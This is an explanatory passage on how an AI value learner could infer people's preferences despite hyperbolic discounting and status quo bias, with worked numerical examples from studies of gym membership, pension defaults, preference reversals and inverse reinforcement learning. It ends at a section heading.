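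In the Berkeley experiment, 59% of participants chose to make it more likely that one of their advance decisions would count. The people whose work choices had shown present bias tended to choose this and the others did not, which suggests that both measures reflected something real. But Augenblick and colleagues found demand only for commitment that was free. Elsewhere, according to Halevy, 35% of workers took up pay schemes that committed them, and 11% of smokers opened savings accounts designed to help them quit.

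Low demand for commitment doesn't show that impatience is harmless. People who don't foresee that they will switch have no reason to seek commitment, and those who do may still want the freedom to deal with an emergency. On the other hand, some people may accept a free commitment without much thought. Signing up also shows only that the planner disagrees with the person she will be in December, who might object to the commitment.

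### An unknown risk of losing the reward

In 1998 Peter Sozou proposed that sensible caution could produce the hyperbolic curve. Delayed rewards sometimes never arrive, because the person who promised them dies, goes bankrupt or forgets. If the hazard rate is a constant h per month, a reward survives for t months with probability e^(−ht), so someone who cares only about expected reward should discount exponentially.

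But she usually doesn't know h. Suppose her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out, she should average the survival probability over every possible risk:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

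This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first because a high-risk promise will probably fail early. A promise that has lasted ten months is probably safe, so an eleventh month adds little danger.

People seem to take such risks into account. The same paper reports that they discount more steeply when a promise comes from fictional characters they consider untrustworthy. It also cites evidence that their estimates of the chance of being paid decline hyperbolically with delay. But *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's explanation does not allow for a simple dislike of waiting.

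### Ten safe months

Sozou's argument justifies the first two rows of the preference reversal table, where the woman makes both choices today. The third row is different because by then she has more evidence. If the promise has survived for s months, Bayes' rule multiplies her original beliefs by the probability of surviving that long:

e^(−h/k) × e^(−hs) = e^(−h(1/k + s))

Her beliefs still follow an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks). With k = 1, ten safe months reduce the expected hazard from 1 a month to 1/11. The 15 due in another month is now worth:

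15 / (1 + 1/11) = 13.75

This is more than 10, so she waits as planned. A person who still discounts with k = 1 values the 15 at 7.5 and takes the 10, because she treats the promise as if it were new, even though it has held for ten months.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), argue that Sozou's model cannot explain real reversals and "predicts just the opposite". In their example, most people in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but they put it off as April 1 approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin say that someone who reasons as Sozou describes would become even more determined not to delay.

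That last step goes slightly too far. The woman waiting for 15 values it 1.375 times as much as the 10, both at the start (1.25 against 0.91) and after ten months (13.75 against 10), because her original calculation already allowed for the choice mattering only if the promise survived. The main objection still stands, because her resolve should not weaken. Halevy had proved more generally, in his 2005 paper, that a person who updates her beliefs correctly and otherwise discounts exponentially has no reason to abandon a plan, even though she will show declining impatience if the risk falls over time.

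A person who fits Sozou's explanation would be consistent but not stationary. Fifteen of the 117 students in the experiment fit that description, but only about half of the fifteen were more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones. Sozou's explanation therefore fits about eight of the students.

If a different stranger offers the choice in month 10, taking the 10 is reasonable, because the first stranger's reliability is little evidence of the second's. But if the woman had expected a new stranger, she would have planned to take the 10 from the beginning. Uncertainty about the risk can justify waiting or not waiting, but it can't justify planning to wait and then switching when everything has gone as expected.

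### Fruit that might ripen early

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can make switching the best choice. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more food but will probably ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early. Crows may eat the fruit before the blackbird does.

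In a simplified version, raspberries are worth 10 and blackberries 15. Fruit has an 80% chance of escaping the crows each day. Each bush has a 25% chance of ripening on day 1. Otherwise, the raspberries ripen on day 2 and the blackberries on day 4.

| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6.4 = 6.80 | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6.14 = 7.61 |
| After day 1, if neither has ripened | 8.00 | 7.68 |

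The bird should begin with the blackberries, mainly because they might ripen early. If they don't, that chance has gone, and the bird should switch to the raspberries. The switch is a correct response to new information, though to an observer it looks like lost patience. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that this kind of switch occurs under a fairly wide range of assumptions about timing, but not all.

They suggest that animals and people have evolved urges that suit situations like this. The urges can mislead them when a reward has a fixed date and cannot come early. In experiments, pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, and could change their choice before the food arrived. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to change. Few used this key at first, but after many rounds, a large fraction of those that had often switched to the smaller reward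 began to peck it and wait for the larger one. They had apparently learned to guard against an urge that left them with less food.

This explanation fits the birds well, but its claim about typical conditions in the evolutionary past is hard to check. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves say that a proper test would need to examine the decisions each species usually faces.

### Which switches are errors

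Suppose an assistant sees that the woman planned to wait for the 15 but chooses the 10 in month 10. If the 15 might have arrived early and hasn't, Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation can make her switch sensible. If both dates were fixed and the promise has held, the switch is still an error under both their explanation and Sozou's. If her rent is due and she has run out of cash, she has a good reason to switch without either explanation, and holding her to the plan could harm her.

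A switch with no such reason also makes her easy to exploit. Suppose she is promised 10 in month 10. Today she would pay 0.30 to exchange it for 15 in month 11, because the exchange is worth 0.34 to her. In month 10 she would pay another 2 to change back, because she would get 8 immediately after the fee, and she values the delayed 15 at only 7.5. She ends up with the original 10, minus the 2.30 she paid for the two exchanges. Both today and in month 10, she would prefer keeping the original promise and paying nothing to this outcome.

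The assistant can therefore tell that one of her two choices was a mistake without knowing which. If she discounted only because she doubted the promise, the mistake was taking the 10, because the 15 was worth 13.75 by then. If she instead cares more about the present, the assistant can't determine from the calculation whether to follow her plan or what she wants on the day.

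## Inferring values from people whose preferences change with delay

People with the same tastes and the same discount curve can behave differently when a plan conflicts with a later temptation. Some don't anticipate the temptation, some avoid it, and some stick to the plan despite it. A value learner therefore needs a model of how a person handles her changing preferences before it can infer what she wants.

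### One gym and three kinds of agent

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. She can go home or buy a membership, which lowers her satisfaction by 1 unit. If she buys it, she can then go home or exercise. Exercising lowers her satisfaction by 16 units and raises it by 30 one step later. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a gain or loss t steps away keeps 1/(1 + t) of its value.

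Before she joins, the whole plan is worth:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Going home is worth 0, so she likes the plan. After she has paid, exercising is worth:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now she would rather go home, although she has learned nothing new. What she does depends on which kind of agent she is:

| Agent | How she plans | What she does | Value of the result, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes the best plan at each step and assumes she will follow it | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
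| Sophisticated | Predicts her later choices and plans around them | Goes home without buying | 0 |
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan she made at the start | Buys the membership and exercises | +1 |

All three agents would behave identically if they discounted exponentially, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting will misread some of them. An exponential discounter would pay for a gym membership and then go straight home only if she enjoyed buying memberships. The learner could dismiss one wasted membership as noise, but not if she wastes one every January. To this learner, the sophisticated woman looks like someone who cares little about fitness or is very impatient about everything.

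A contract with a fine of 2 for skipping the session would help distinguish the naive woman from the sophisticated one. The sophisticated woman would want the contract because it would make skipping (−2) worse than exercising (−1), so she would carry out the plan she values at +1. The naive woman would see no need for it.

To predict a resolute person, a learner also needs to know when she made her plan. The woman who could have 10 at once or 15 a month later would take the 10 if she planned that day. If she were resolute and had planned ten months earlier, she would wait for the 15. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents trained with hyperbolic discounting need policies that depend on elapsed time to act consistently. An earlier method whose policies did not depend on elapsed time learned more slowly and earned less.

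Sophisticated people raise a different difficulty, because their plans can depend on how they will break a tie. If k = 1, someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later. But a step earlier she values those rewards at 1/2 and 2/3, so she cares which one she will pick. Skalse and Abate assume that she chooses between tied options with equal probability.

### The donut shop and the vegetarian café

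Evans and colleagues built a learner that jointly infers a person's values and how she plans. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A simple liking for donuts doesn't explain this, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she is naive and didn't foresee that she would be tempted. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

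For example, suppose a donut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 a step later, when Alice regrets it. A café meal is worth nothing on arrival but 10 a step later. The nearer donut shop is three steps away, the café is six, and k = 1:

| Where Alice is | Value of a donut | Value of the café | Where she heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/4 − 4/5 = 1.20 | 10/8 = 1.25 | Café |
| At the door of the second donut shop, two steps from the café | 8 − 4/2 = 6 | 10/4 = 2.50 | Donut shop |

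If Alice never chose at random, a learner that knew every other number could conclude that the café's later benefit was between 9.6 and 24. If the benefit were lower, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second one. Her lapse is informative, as *Human irrationality* found for other biases, if the learner knows what kind of lapse it is.

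Evans and colleagues' learner doesn't know this in advance. It works in three steps:

1. It considers many possible people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate k, a level of random error, and a type: no discounting, naive or sophisticated.
2. It simulates how each possible person would walk. A naive person predicts her later choices using the discounts she applies today. A sophisticated person knows that rewards will loom larger once she is close to them.
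3. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the people who would have been likely to take the observed route.

The learner then received data on three trips by one person, two to the donut chain and one to the café. It still assigned a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

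The 0.59 probability is only slightly better than even odds, and it depends on what the learner assumed beforehand. The learner started by treating every value within set ranges as equally likely, and the probability rises if it starts by treating very noisy choices as less likely. The inference is also less certain if Beth could have false beliefs. If a nearby noodle shop is closed, she might have taken the detour because she thought it was open, rather than to avoid donuts.

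Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips suggesting that she liked the café. These judges rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were better explanations than time inconsistency for this group, as they were for the learner.

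Finally, 50 people saw the same three trips as the learner, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that human judges generally agree with the learner. Even a large majority might only show that the judges shared the learner's assumption that giving in to temptation is a mistake. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

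### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and Abate proved that even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter's behavior generally leaves her rewards too ambiguous to compute the right policy under a different discount function. An assistant that tries to correct her discounting faces this problem, because it must infer her rewards using one discount function and then plan with another.

The gym example shows how this happens. Suppose a learner knows that the woman is naive and knows her discount curve exactly. It still can't tell these two accounts of her rewards apart:

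| | She wants to be fit | She likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value she sees in buying | 1 | 1 |
| Value she sees in exercising once she has bought | −1 | −1 |
| Buying and exercising, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Buying and going home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

Boltzmann-rational choices depend only on the differences in value between the available actions. Those differences are the same whether a person wants to be fit or merely likes signing up for the gym, so she buys memberships and skips exercise at the same rates in both cases. But an assistant that plans without discounting would take her to the gym in the first case and let her go home in the second.

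If the woman is sophisticated, rewards of −1, −1 and 0 would explain her behaviour as well as the true rewards do, but they would imply that the gym does her no good.

The exact result compares two discount functions, d₁ and d₂. The person acts on d₁, and the assistant plans with d₂. Each may be naive, sophisticated or resolute, with some random error. If d₁(1) and d₂(1) differ, then in nearly every environment, any reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ with two properties:

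- The person behaves identically under R₁ and R₂.
- The policy computed with d₂ is different for R₁ and R₂.

If the assistant discounts exponentially with a factor other than d₁(1), at least one rival even makes a different policy optimal. "Nearly every environment" means any environment where an action can affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end. Another theorem covers discount functions that agree at the first step and differ later, but it guarantees a problem only in some environments.

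Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which rewards a learner can't distinguish when the person is naive or sophisticated. Let Q(s, a) be the value she sees in action a when she is in situation s. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) can be any number for each situation s, as long as it is the same for every action available there. In the table, Φ is 30 at the final step and 0 everywhere else. They have no equally exact description for resolute agents.

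The theorems also apply to two exponential discounters with different rates, so hyperbolic discounting isn't uniquely hard to learn from. It differs in that people call it a bias, which gives an assistant a reason to plan with a different discount curve. An assistant that only had to copy the woman's choices in the same environment could use either account in the table.

The results cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic discounting can give endless tasks an infinite value. They also assume that the learner knows the discount function, and they don't show whether real people are mostly naive, sophisticated or resolute.

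They also prove only that a rival reward function exists, not that a sensible learner would infer it. Few people buy gym memberships for fun, and a learner given this fact could favour the account in which she wants to be fit. The learner could also arrange for her to be offered the benefit without the exercise, and her response would help show whether she valued the benefit at 30 or at nothing.

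Economists often have to estimate the discount function as well as the utility function. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies sophisticated people with a present-bias factor b and an ordinary discount factor δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove that, for any values of b and δ, some utility function fits a person's choices perfectly.

Some researchers assume that an action is equally pleasant now in two situations that lead to different futures. For example, a training session might feel the same whether or not a runner has a race next month. If she trains more when she has a race, the difference shows how much she cares about the future. Two such assumptions usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of b and δ.

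But the estimates of b and δ are likely to be imprecise. With b = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, a reward one period away has a weight of 0.72, and swapping the two numbers gives the same weight. For a reward two periods away, the weight is 0.576 with the original numbers and 0.648 with them swapped, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. Abbring and colleagues instead recommend looking directly for preference reversals and demand for commitment.

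Much of the field still assumes these difficulties away. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL and its counterpart in economics, and sets up both with rational choosers and a single exponential discount factor.

### Whose preference counts?

Even a learner that knew all of Alice's rewards would have to decide which of her conflicting preferences to follow. Evans and colleagues settle this by defining the café as preferred if its total value without discounting is higher. In their numerical example, the café's total is 10 and the donut's is 4. At the donut shop's door, though, Alice valued the donut at 6 and the café at 2.50. Her preference for the donut at that moment is a mistake only if discounting is not part of her values.

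An assistant that removes the discounting favors a person's earlier preferences over her later ones. In the gym example, removing it makes the plan worth 13, so the assistant follows the preference the woman had when she was about to join and overrules the one she has just after paying.

It can even overrule both of them. Suppose the benefit of exercise is 26 instead of 30. The plan is then worth −0.33 before she joins, so she doesn't want a membership, and if she had one she wouldn't want to use it. Without discounting, the plan is still worth +9, so the assistant signs her up. One step before she had to decide, she would have agreed with it:

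−1/2 − 16/3 + 26/4 = +0.67

Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks that eventually end, a hyperbolic discounter who compares two courses of action from far enough in advance will prefer the one with the higher total reward before discounting.

The best argument for the earlier self is that other selves often agree with her. In the original example, before the woman joins, she wants to exercise, and she will be glad she did once the effort is over. She objects only when she is about to start. But this argument depends on the benefit really being worth 30. If she just likes signing up, she won't be glad later, and her choices look the same in both cases.

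People may also disapprove of their own impulses. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses someone who clicks on celebrity gossip but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does. It argues that a recommender system can't infer this second preference from behaviour and would almost certainly have to ask her. Her answer would be evidence that the impulse doesn't reflect her values, but not necessarily that an earlier plan does, since she may disapprove even as she clicks.

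A learner that simply follows behaviour isn't neutral either. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), data such as clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when people make many choices quickly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what users must do to overcome this. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, her impulsive side decides how long she stays, and the algorithm maximises the time she spends.

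Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for 10 minutes on average, and a useful one that she would rather see keeps her watching for 4. She has to refuse the tempting video more than 60% of the time before the useful one gets more watch time on average. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only users who look far enough ahead will teach the algorithm to recommend the useful video. Users need much less foresight if they can show disapproval with a small effort, such as an extra click. The model assumes that users' reflective preferences are the right ones, so it shows what such users lose by following their impulses, but not that the impulses are mistakes.

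However, the earlier self is also biased. When the woman joins the gym, she counts 16 units of effort as only 8, which makes it easy to commit her later self to the full 16.

The later self may also have a good reason to be impatient. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models people who draw a new discount factor at each date. Suppose a man's factor is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. When he plans for a future date, he uses the average, 0.6, and prefers 100 to an earlier 50. If he draws 0.4 when that date arrives, the 100 is worth only 40 to him and he takes the 50. An assistant that held him to his plan would be using his average patience to overrule the patience he has that day.

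A strong preference for immediate rewards does not always mean that an earlier self would object. Ericson and Laibson (2018) introduced the term "present-focused preferences" for a broad class of models in which people prioritize present experience. People with such preferences need not be time inconsistent or want commitment.

Another option is to ask the person at the end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events partly by whether the person's final preferences support it. In the gym example, this favours exercise if the assistant asks after she has enjoyed the benefit, but not if it asks just after she has made the effort. A system that aims for final approval may also try to change what people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing alignment methods may reward such questionable influence when people's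 reward functions can change. Hyperbolic discounting alone doesn't change the woman's reward function, but being pushed to exercise for a year might.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change over time, and argues that which judgement to follow depends on the reason for the change. If people have thought more carefully, the later judgement deserves more weight. This test doesn't help with someone who plans to go to the gym but no longer wants to when the time comes, because the only change is that the effort is closer.

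It may sometimes be possible to satisfy every self. Rasmusen (2012) treats a smoker's present and future selves as parties who could compensate each other. The woman at the gym could similarly give herself a treat worth 3 when she exercises and give up 3 units of satisfaction at the next step in return. Exercising would then be worth −13 + 27/2 = +0.5 once she had paid for her membership, and the whole plan would be worth +1.5 before she joined. Her final self would get 27 instead of 30, which is still much better than nothing.

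Rasmusen warns that such a deal works only if the future self has enough income to pay and the present self accepts. The woman might get through one session by buying a treat on credit, but she can't borrow against her future fitness.

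## Preference for the status quo

Someone who signs up for a gym and never goes may keep paying for years because the payments are automatic and cancelling takes effort. A value-learning system that counted each renewal as a choice would infer she likes being a member. Preference for the status quo raises this problem constantly, since people leave most things unchanged on most days.

### Car colours and health plans

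The standard demonstration is Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Each question had a neutral version, in which all the options were new, and other versions in which one option was already in place, such as shares inherited from a great-uncle. Each student saw only one version of a question.

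One question asked about the colour of a new car. With four colours on offer, 22% of students chose red in the neutral version. When red was the status quo, 53% chose it, and when another colour was, only 15% did. Pooling all such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two equations:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when something else is = 0.83 × neutral share

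If half of people would choose an option in the neutral version, about 59% therefore choose it when it is the status quo and 41% when another option is. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. For example, an option that 10% would choose in the neutral version rises to about 25%.

The students had no money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the effect to be stronger in real life, where people have habits and past decisions to defend, so they also looked at Harvard employees' health insurance. Only about 3% of employees switched plans each year. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent enrollees.

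Some long-standing members may have had a good reason to stay, because they could have lost their doctor by switching to a newer plan. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their own doctors, 466 people moved to it from the old plan in one year, which was 60% of all transfers.

Wanting to keep the same doctor can't explain why university staff rarely changed their pension allocations. Staff could change how they split new contributions between bonds and shares every year at no cost, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. Only a third thought their original split had been an informed choice. Even so, new members chose much the same splits as old ones, so the lack of changes doesn't show that people had the wrong split.

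In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the imaginary decisions online with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in decisions about safety budgets, investments and job offers, but little or no sign of it for car colours. They suggest this is because people know which colours they like, and changing a colour costs nothing and involves no uncertainty, though their data couldn't test this explanation. If they are right, the status quo influences people most when their preferences are least clear, which is also when a learner has the least other evidence.

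### Defaults and pensions

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out system, where people get something unless they refuse it, with an opt-in system, where they have to ask for it. For yes-or-no decisions, opt-out raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

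The results varied widely. Opt-out defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 of the datasets, made no clear difference in ten, and lowered it in two. Time to think may be one reason for the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that defaults had little or no effect when people took longer to decide.

Workplace pensions are the best-known application. Beshears, Choi and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Default Options for Retirement Saving Outcomes* that, in standard theory, people with well-defined preferences should opt out of any default that doesn't suit them. In practice, many take a long time to act. Among workers who had to sign up for themselves, about 25% had joined the pension plan after one month and about 80% after 20 months, according to a graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. A learner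 that inferred preferences from enrollment at one month would have concluded that about three-quarters of these workers didn't want a pension, although most of that group were going to join.

Automatic enrolment raises savings less than its early results suggested, because employees who are not automatically enrolled catch up over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that the policies raised savings by an average of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6%, and automatic increases on top added 0.2%.

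Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

- Employees who were not enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over time.
- Many employees opted out of the automatic increases.
- Many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- People withdrew 42% of their pension balances as cash when they left a firm.

Earlier research estimated that about 85% of employees accepted automatic increases in their retirement contributions, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. When Choi and colleagues observed what employees in 21 plans did as increases came due, only 43% accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. The earlier research had treated people who had not yet objected as people who agreed, and a value learner could easily do the same.

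The withdrawals are ambiguous too. These workers may never have wanted to save so much and corrected the default when they got the chance, or they may have wanted to save, but present bias made the cash too tempting. Choi and colleagues mention a model in which present bias first makes automatic enrolment effective and later undoes its effect.

### Why people stay put

Switching costs are the simplest good reason to keep the status quo. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Taha Choukhmane in which changing a pension contribution costs a worker the equivalent of $250 in money and trouble. When workers change jobs often and have to wait for the right to keep their employer's contributions, that cost is enough to explain why many don't act. But switching costs can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appeared in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's hypothetical decisions, where switching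 was free.

Uncertainty about the alternative can also make staying reasonable. Suppose a man picks one of two garages at random and the mechanic turns out to be reliable. He has no reason to risk the other garage, so he may go to the first for 20 years. His loyalty shows that he is satisfied, but a learner should not infer from it that he prefers this garage to the other, because he made the original choice at random and has never tried the other one.

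People may also read a default as advice. If they keep it for that reason, their choice is evidence that they trust the designer rather than that they prefer the option. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people think the designer is recommending them. Following this advice makes sense if the designer knows more than they do and wants what they want, but not if the designer earns a commission on the default.

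People may also stick with an arrangement because they aren't paying attention to it. It is sensible not to review every small one, but someone who has forgotten about her pension may be losing a lot of money. Habits can hide preferences in the same way. In 1980, the Schlitz brewery gave unlabelled beers to groups of 100 people who had sworn that they drank at least two six-packs of a rival brand each week, and about half preferred Schlitz. Gal's inertia theory, discussed earlier as an explanation for refused bets, would predict such habits wherever people have no strong preference.

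Coca-Cola's experience suggests that preferring the status quo can also express a value. Blind tasters, including loyal customers, preferred the company's new recipe by a large margin. When the company replaced the old drink, customers wanted the old one back, and by 1988 it was outselling the new one by three to one. Their loyalty was a mistake if they cared only about taste, but they may have cared about keeping a drink they had grown up with.

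### One default, two verdicts

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, examined how much it matters why people keep the default in American workplace pensions. They modelled people who do so because opting out takes effort, because they procrastinate, because they don't pay attention, or because the default anchors their idea of a suitable contribution rate. The best default, and how much good it does, depended on the model.

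A small example shows why. Suppose that 60 workers in a firm would do best to save 6% of their pay and 40 would do best to save 3%. Being at the wrong rate costs a worker $200. All 100 behave as if changing the rate would cost them $250, so none of them ever changes it. The total losses are:

| Policy | Changing really costs $250 | Workers just don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 3% | $12,000 | $12,000 |
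| Default of 6% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Everyone has to choose | $25,000 | $0 |

If changing is a real burden, the firm should set the default at 6% and leave people alone. If the workers just aren't paying attention, it should make them choose. The firm's records can't show which is true, because under either default nobody opts out.

Anchoring is harder still, because workers enrolled at 6% may come to think 6% is right, while those enrolled at 3% come to think 3% is. The example then can't start from a known best rate for each worker. Someone must first choose the welfare-relevant domain, which is the set of choices to keep as evidence of what people value after removing suspected errors. It might include only choices that people made without a default.

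Despite this, Bernheim and colleagues found fairly robust arguments for setting the default at either zero or the highest rate that the employer matches. The argument for zero is that a default that suits hardly anyone pushes people to choose for themselves, as in the last row of the table.

### The reversal tests

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to look for status quo bias in people's judgements. They were writing about whether to raise human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The test has four steps:

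1. Someone judges that increasing a quantity would make things worse.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If so, the current level must be better than those on either side. Ask why.
4. If nobody can give a good reason, suspect status quo bias, because it would be a coincidence if the current level happened to be the best.

Suppose a woman saves 3% of her pay and rejects both 2% and 4%. If her employer matches contributions up to 3%, she has a good reason to stop there. If 3% is just the rate someone in the payroll office entered years ago, her judgement looks suspect. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of a change can also justify staying at 3%, but they don't make it the ideal rate.

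The double reversal test is meant for cases where people do offer such reasons. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage with a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence, and most people would agree that they should. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost everyone would find it absurd for people to damage their brains to prevent this, so it is hard for them to maintain that higher intelligence would be bad.

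The same test works on the pension. The woman earns $5,000 a month, so her 3% puts $150 into her pension. When a new tax takes a third of all contributions, she raises her rate to 4.5%, or $225, so that $150 still reaches the pension. Years later, the government abolishes the tax, and the full $225 will go in unless she lowers her rate. If she thinks she should go back to $150, her original judgement was at least consistent. If she is happy with $225, her original reason for rejecting a higher rate probably wasn't that she needed the money for something else.

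This works by setting two kinds of status quo against each other, the usual level and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. It therefore depends on her judgement about what would be best, and a learner can't use her behaviour instead. If she leaves the rate at 4.5%, she may be happy with it or may not have heard that the tax is gone.

### Keeping what exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* that people have reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. He wrote about an eraser he had used for decades and would have hated to exchange for a new one. On his view, someone who destroys a good painting to make a slightly better one has lost something. Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh the reason to keep things.

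If he is right, some preferences for the status quo pass the reversal test, because a change in either direction would destroy something that people value. His argument covers paintings, friendships and perhaps a long relationship with a doctor, but it doesn't cover a 3% contribution rate, which isn't valuable in itself.

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples is harder to classify as either a bias or a reasonable preference. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, and planners offered the residents many layouts. The residents chose one very like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser consider this a probable case of bias, since the old layout was likely to be inefficient. Cohen's argument doesn't clearly support the residents either, because the mine would destroy the old town whatever they chose, and the new one would only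 be a copy. But a familiar layout might have kept neighbours together, which also has value.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argued that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On subjective theories of rational preference, whether a preference is rational depends on the person's own attitudes, and Nebel argued that these theories give no plausible grounds for condemning the bias. For example, someone who would keep whichever of two paintings she already owned is not contradicting herself if she cares about keeping what she has. On objective theories, some preferences are correct whatever the person thinks. Nebel discussed one such theory, Cohen's view that it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist.

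The subjective defence works only for people who endorse their preference. It fits Coca-Cola's customers, who knew what they were asking for, but not most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. Many of the students didn't notice that one option was the status quo, and those who did said it shouldn't make much difference. The effect on their answers was therefore a mistake by their own standards.

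### What a room reveals

Some learners can infer a person's preferences without watching them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) is based on the idea that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. The learner sees a room once. For each possible reward function, it works out how the person would probably have behaved beforehand, and it favours the reward functions likely to have led to the room's current state.

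In one simulation, a vase stands on the shortest route across a room. The vase is unbroken, so the person who lives there must have been walking around it, and the robot infers that it should do the same. If the vase is in a far corner, where she would never have knocked it over, the robot can infer very little from its being intact.

The method assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so inertia can make its inferences badly wrong. Suppose a woman moves into a flat where the last tenant left a desk under the window, and a year later it is still there. The learner starts with equal probabilities that she prefers the window or the wall, and it assumes that whenever she considers where to put the desk, she picks her preferred place 95% of the time.

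If the learner assumes that she decides afresh every month, it concludes that there is a 95% chance she prefers the window. But suppose she has only a 5% chance of thinking about the desk in any month. The chance that she hasn't thought about it all year is then 0.95¹², or 54%, which gives:

P(desk under the window, if she prefers the window) = 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.95 = 0.98

P(desk under the window, if she prefers the wall) = 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.56

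The probability that she prefers the window is only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.56), or about 63%.

If she is bound to think about it eventually, waiting longer helps, and after ten years the probability is back to about 95%. But if there is a 30% chance that she never thinks about furniture, the probability can't rise above about 74%, however long the desk stays where it is.

Inertia weakens the inference about the vase less, because keeping it intact took effort. A fern that is still alive after a year is good evidence that she wants a fern, since it would have died if she had done nothing. A learner should therefore give more weight, as evidence of preferences, to things that people have to maintain than to things that stay the same by themselves.

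### When the assistant sets the default

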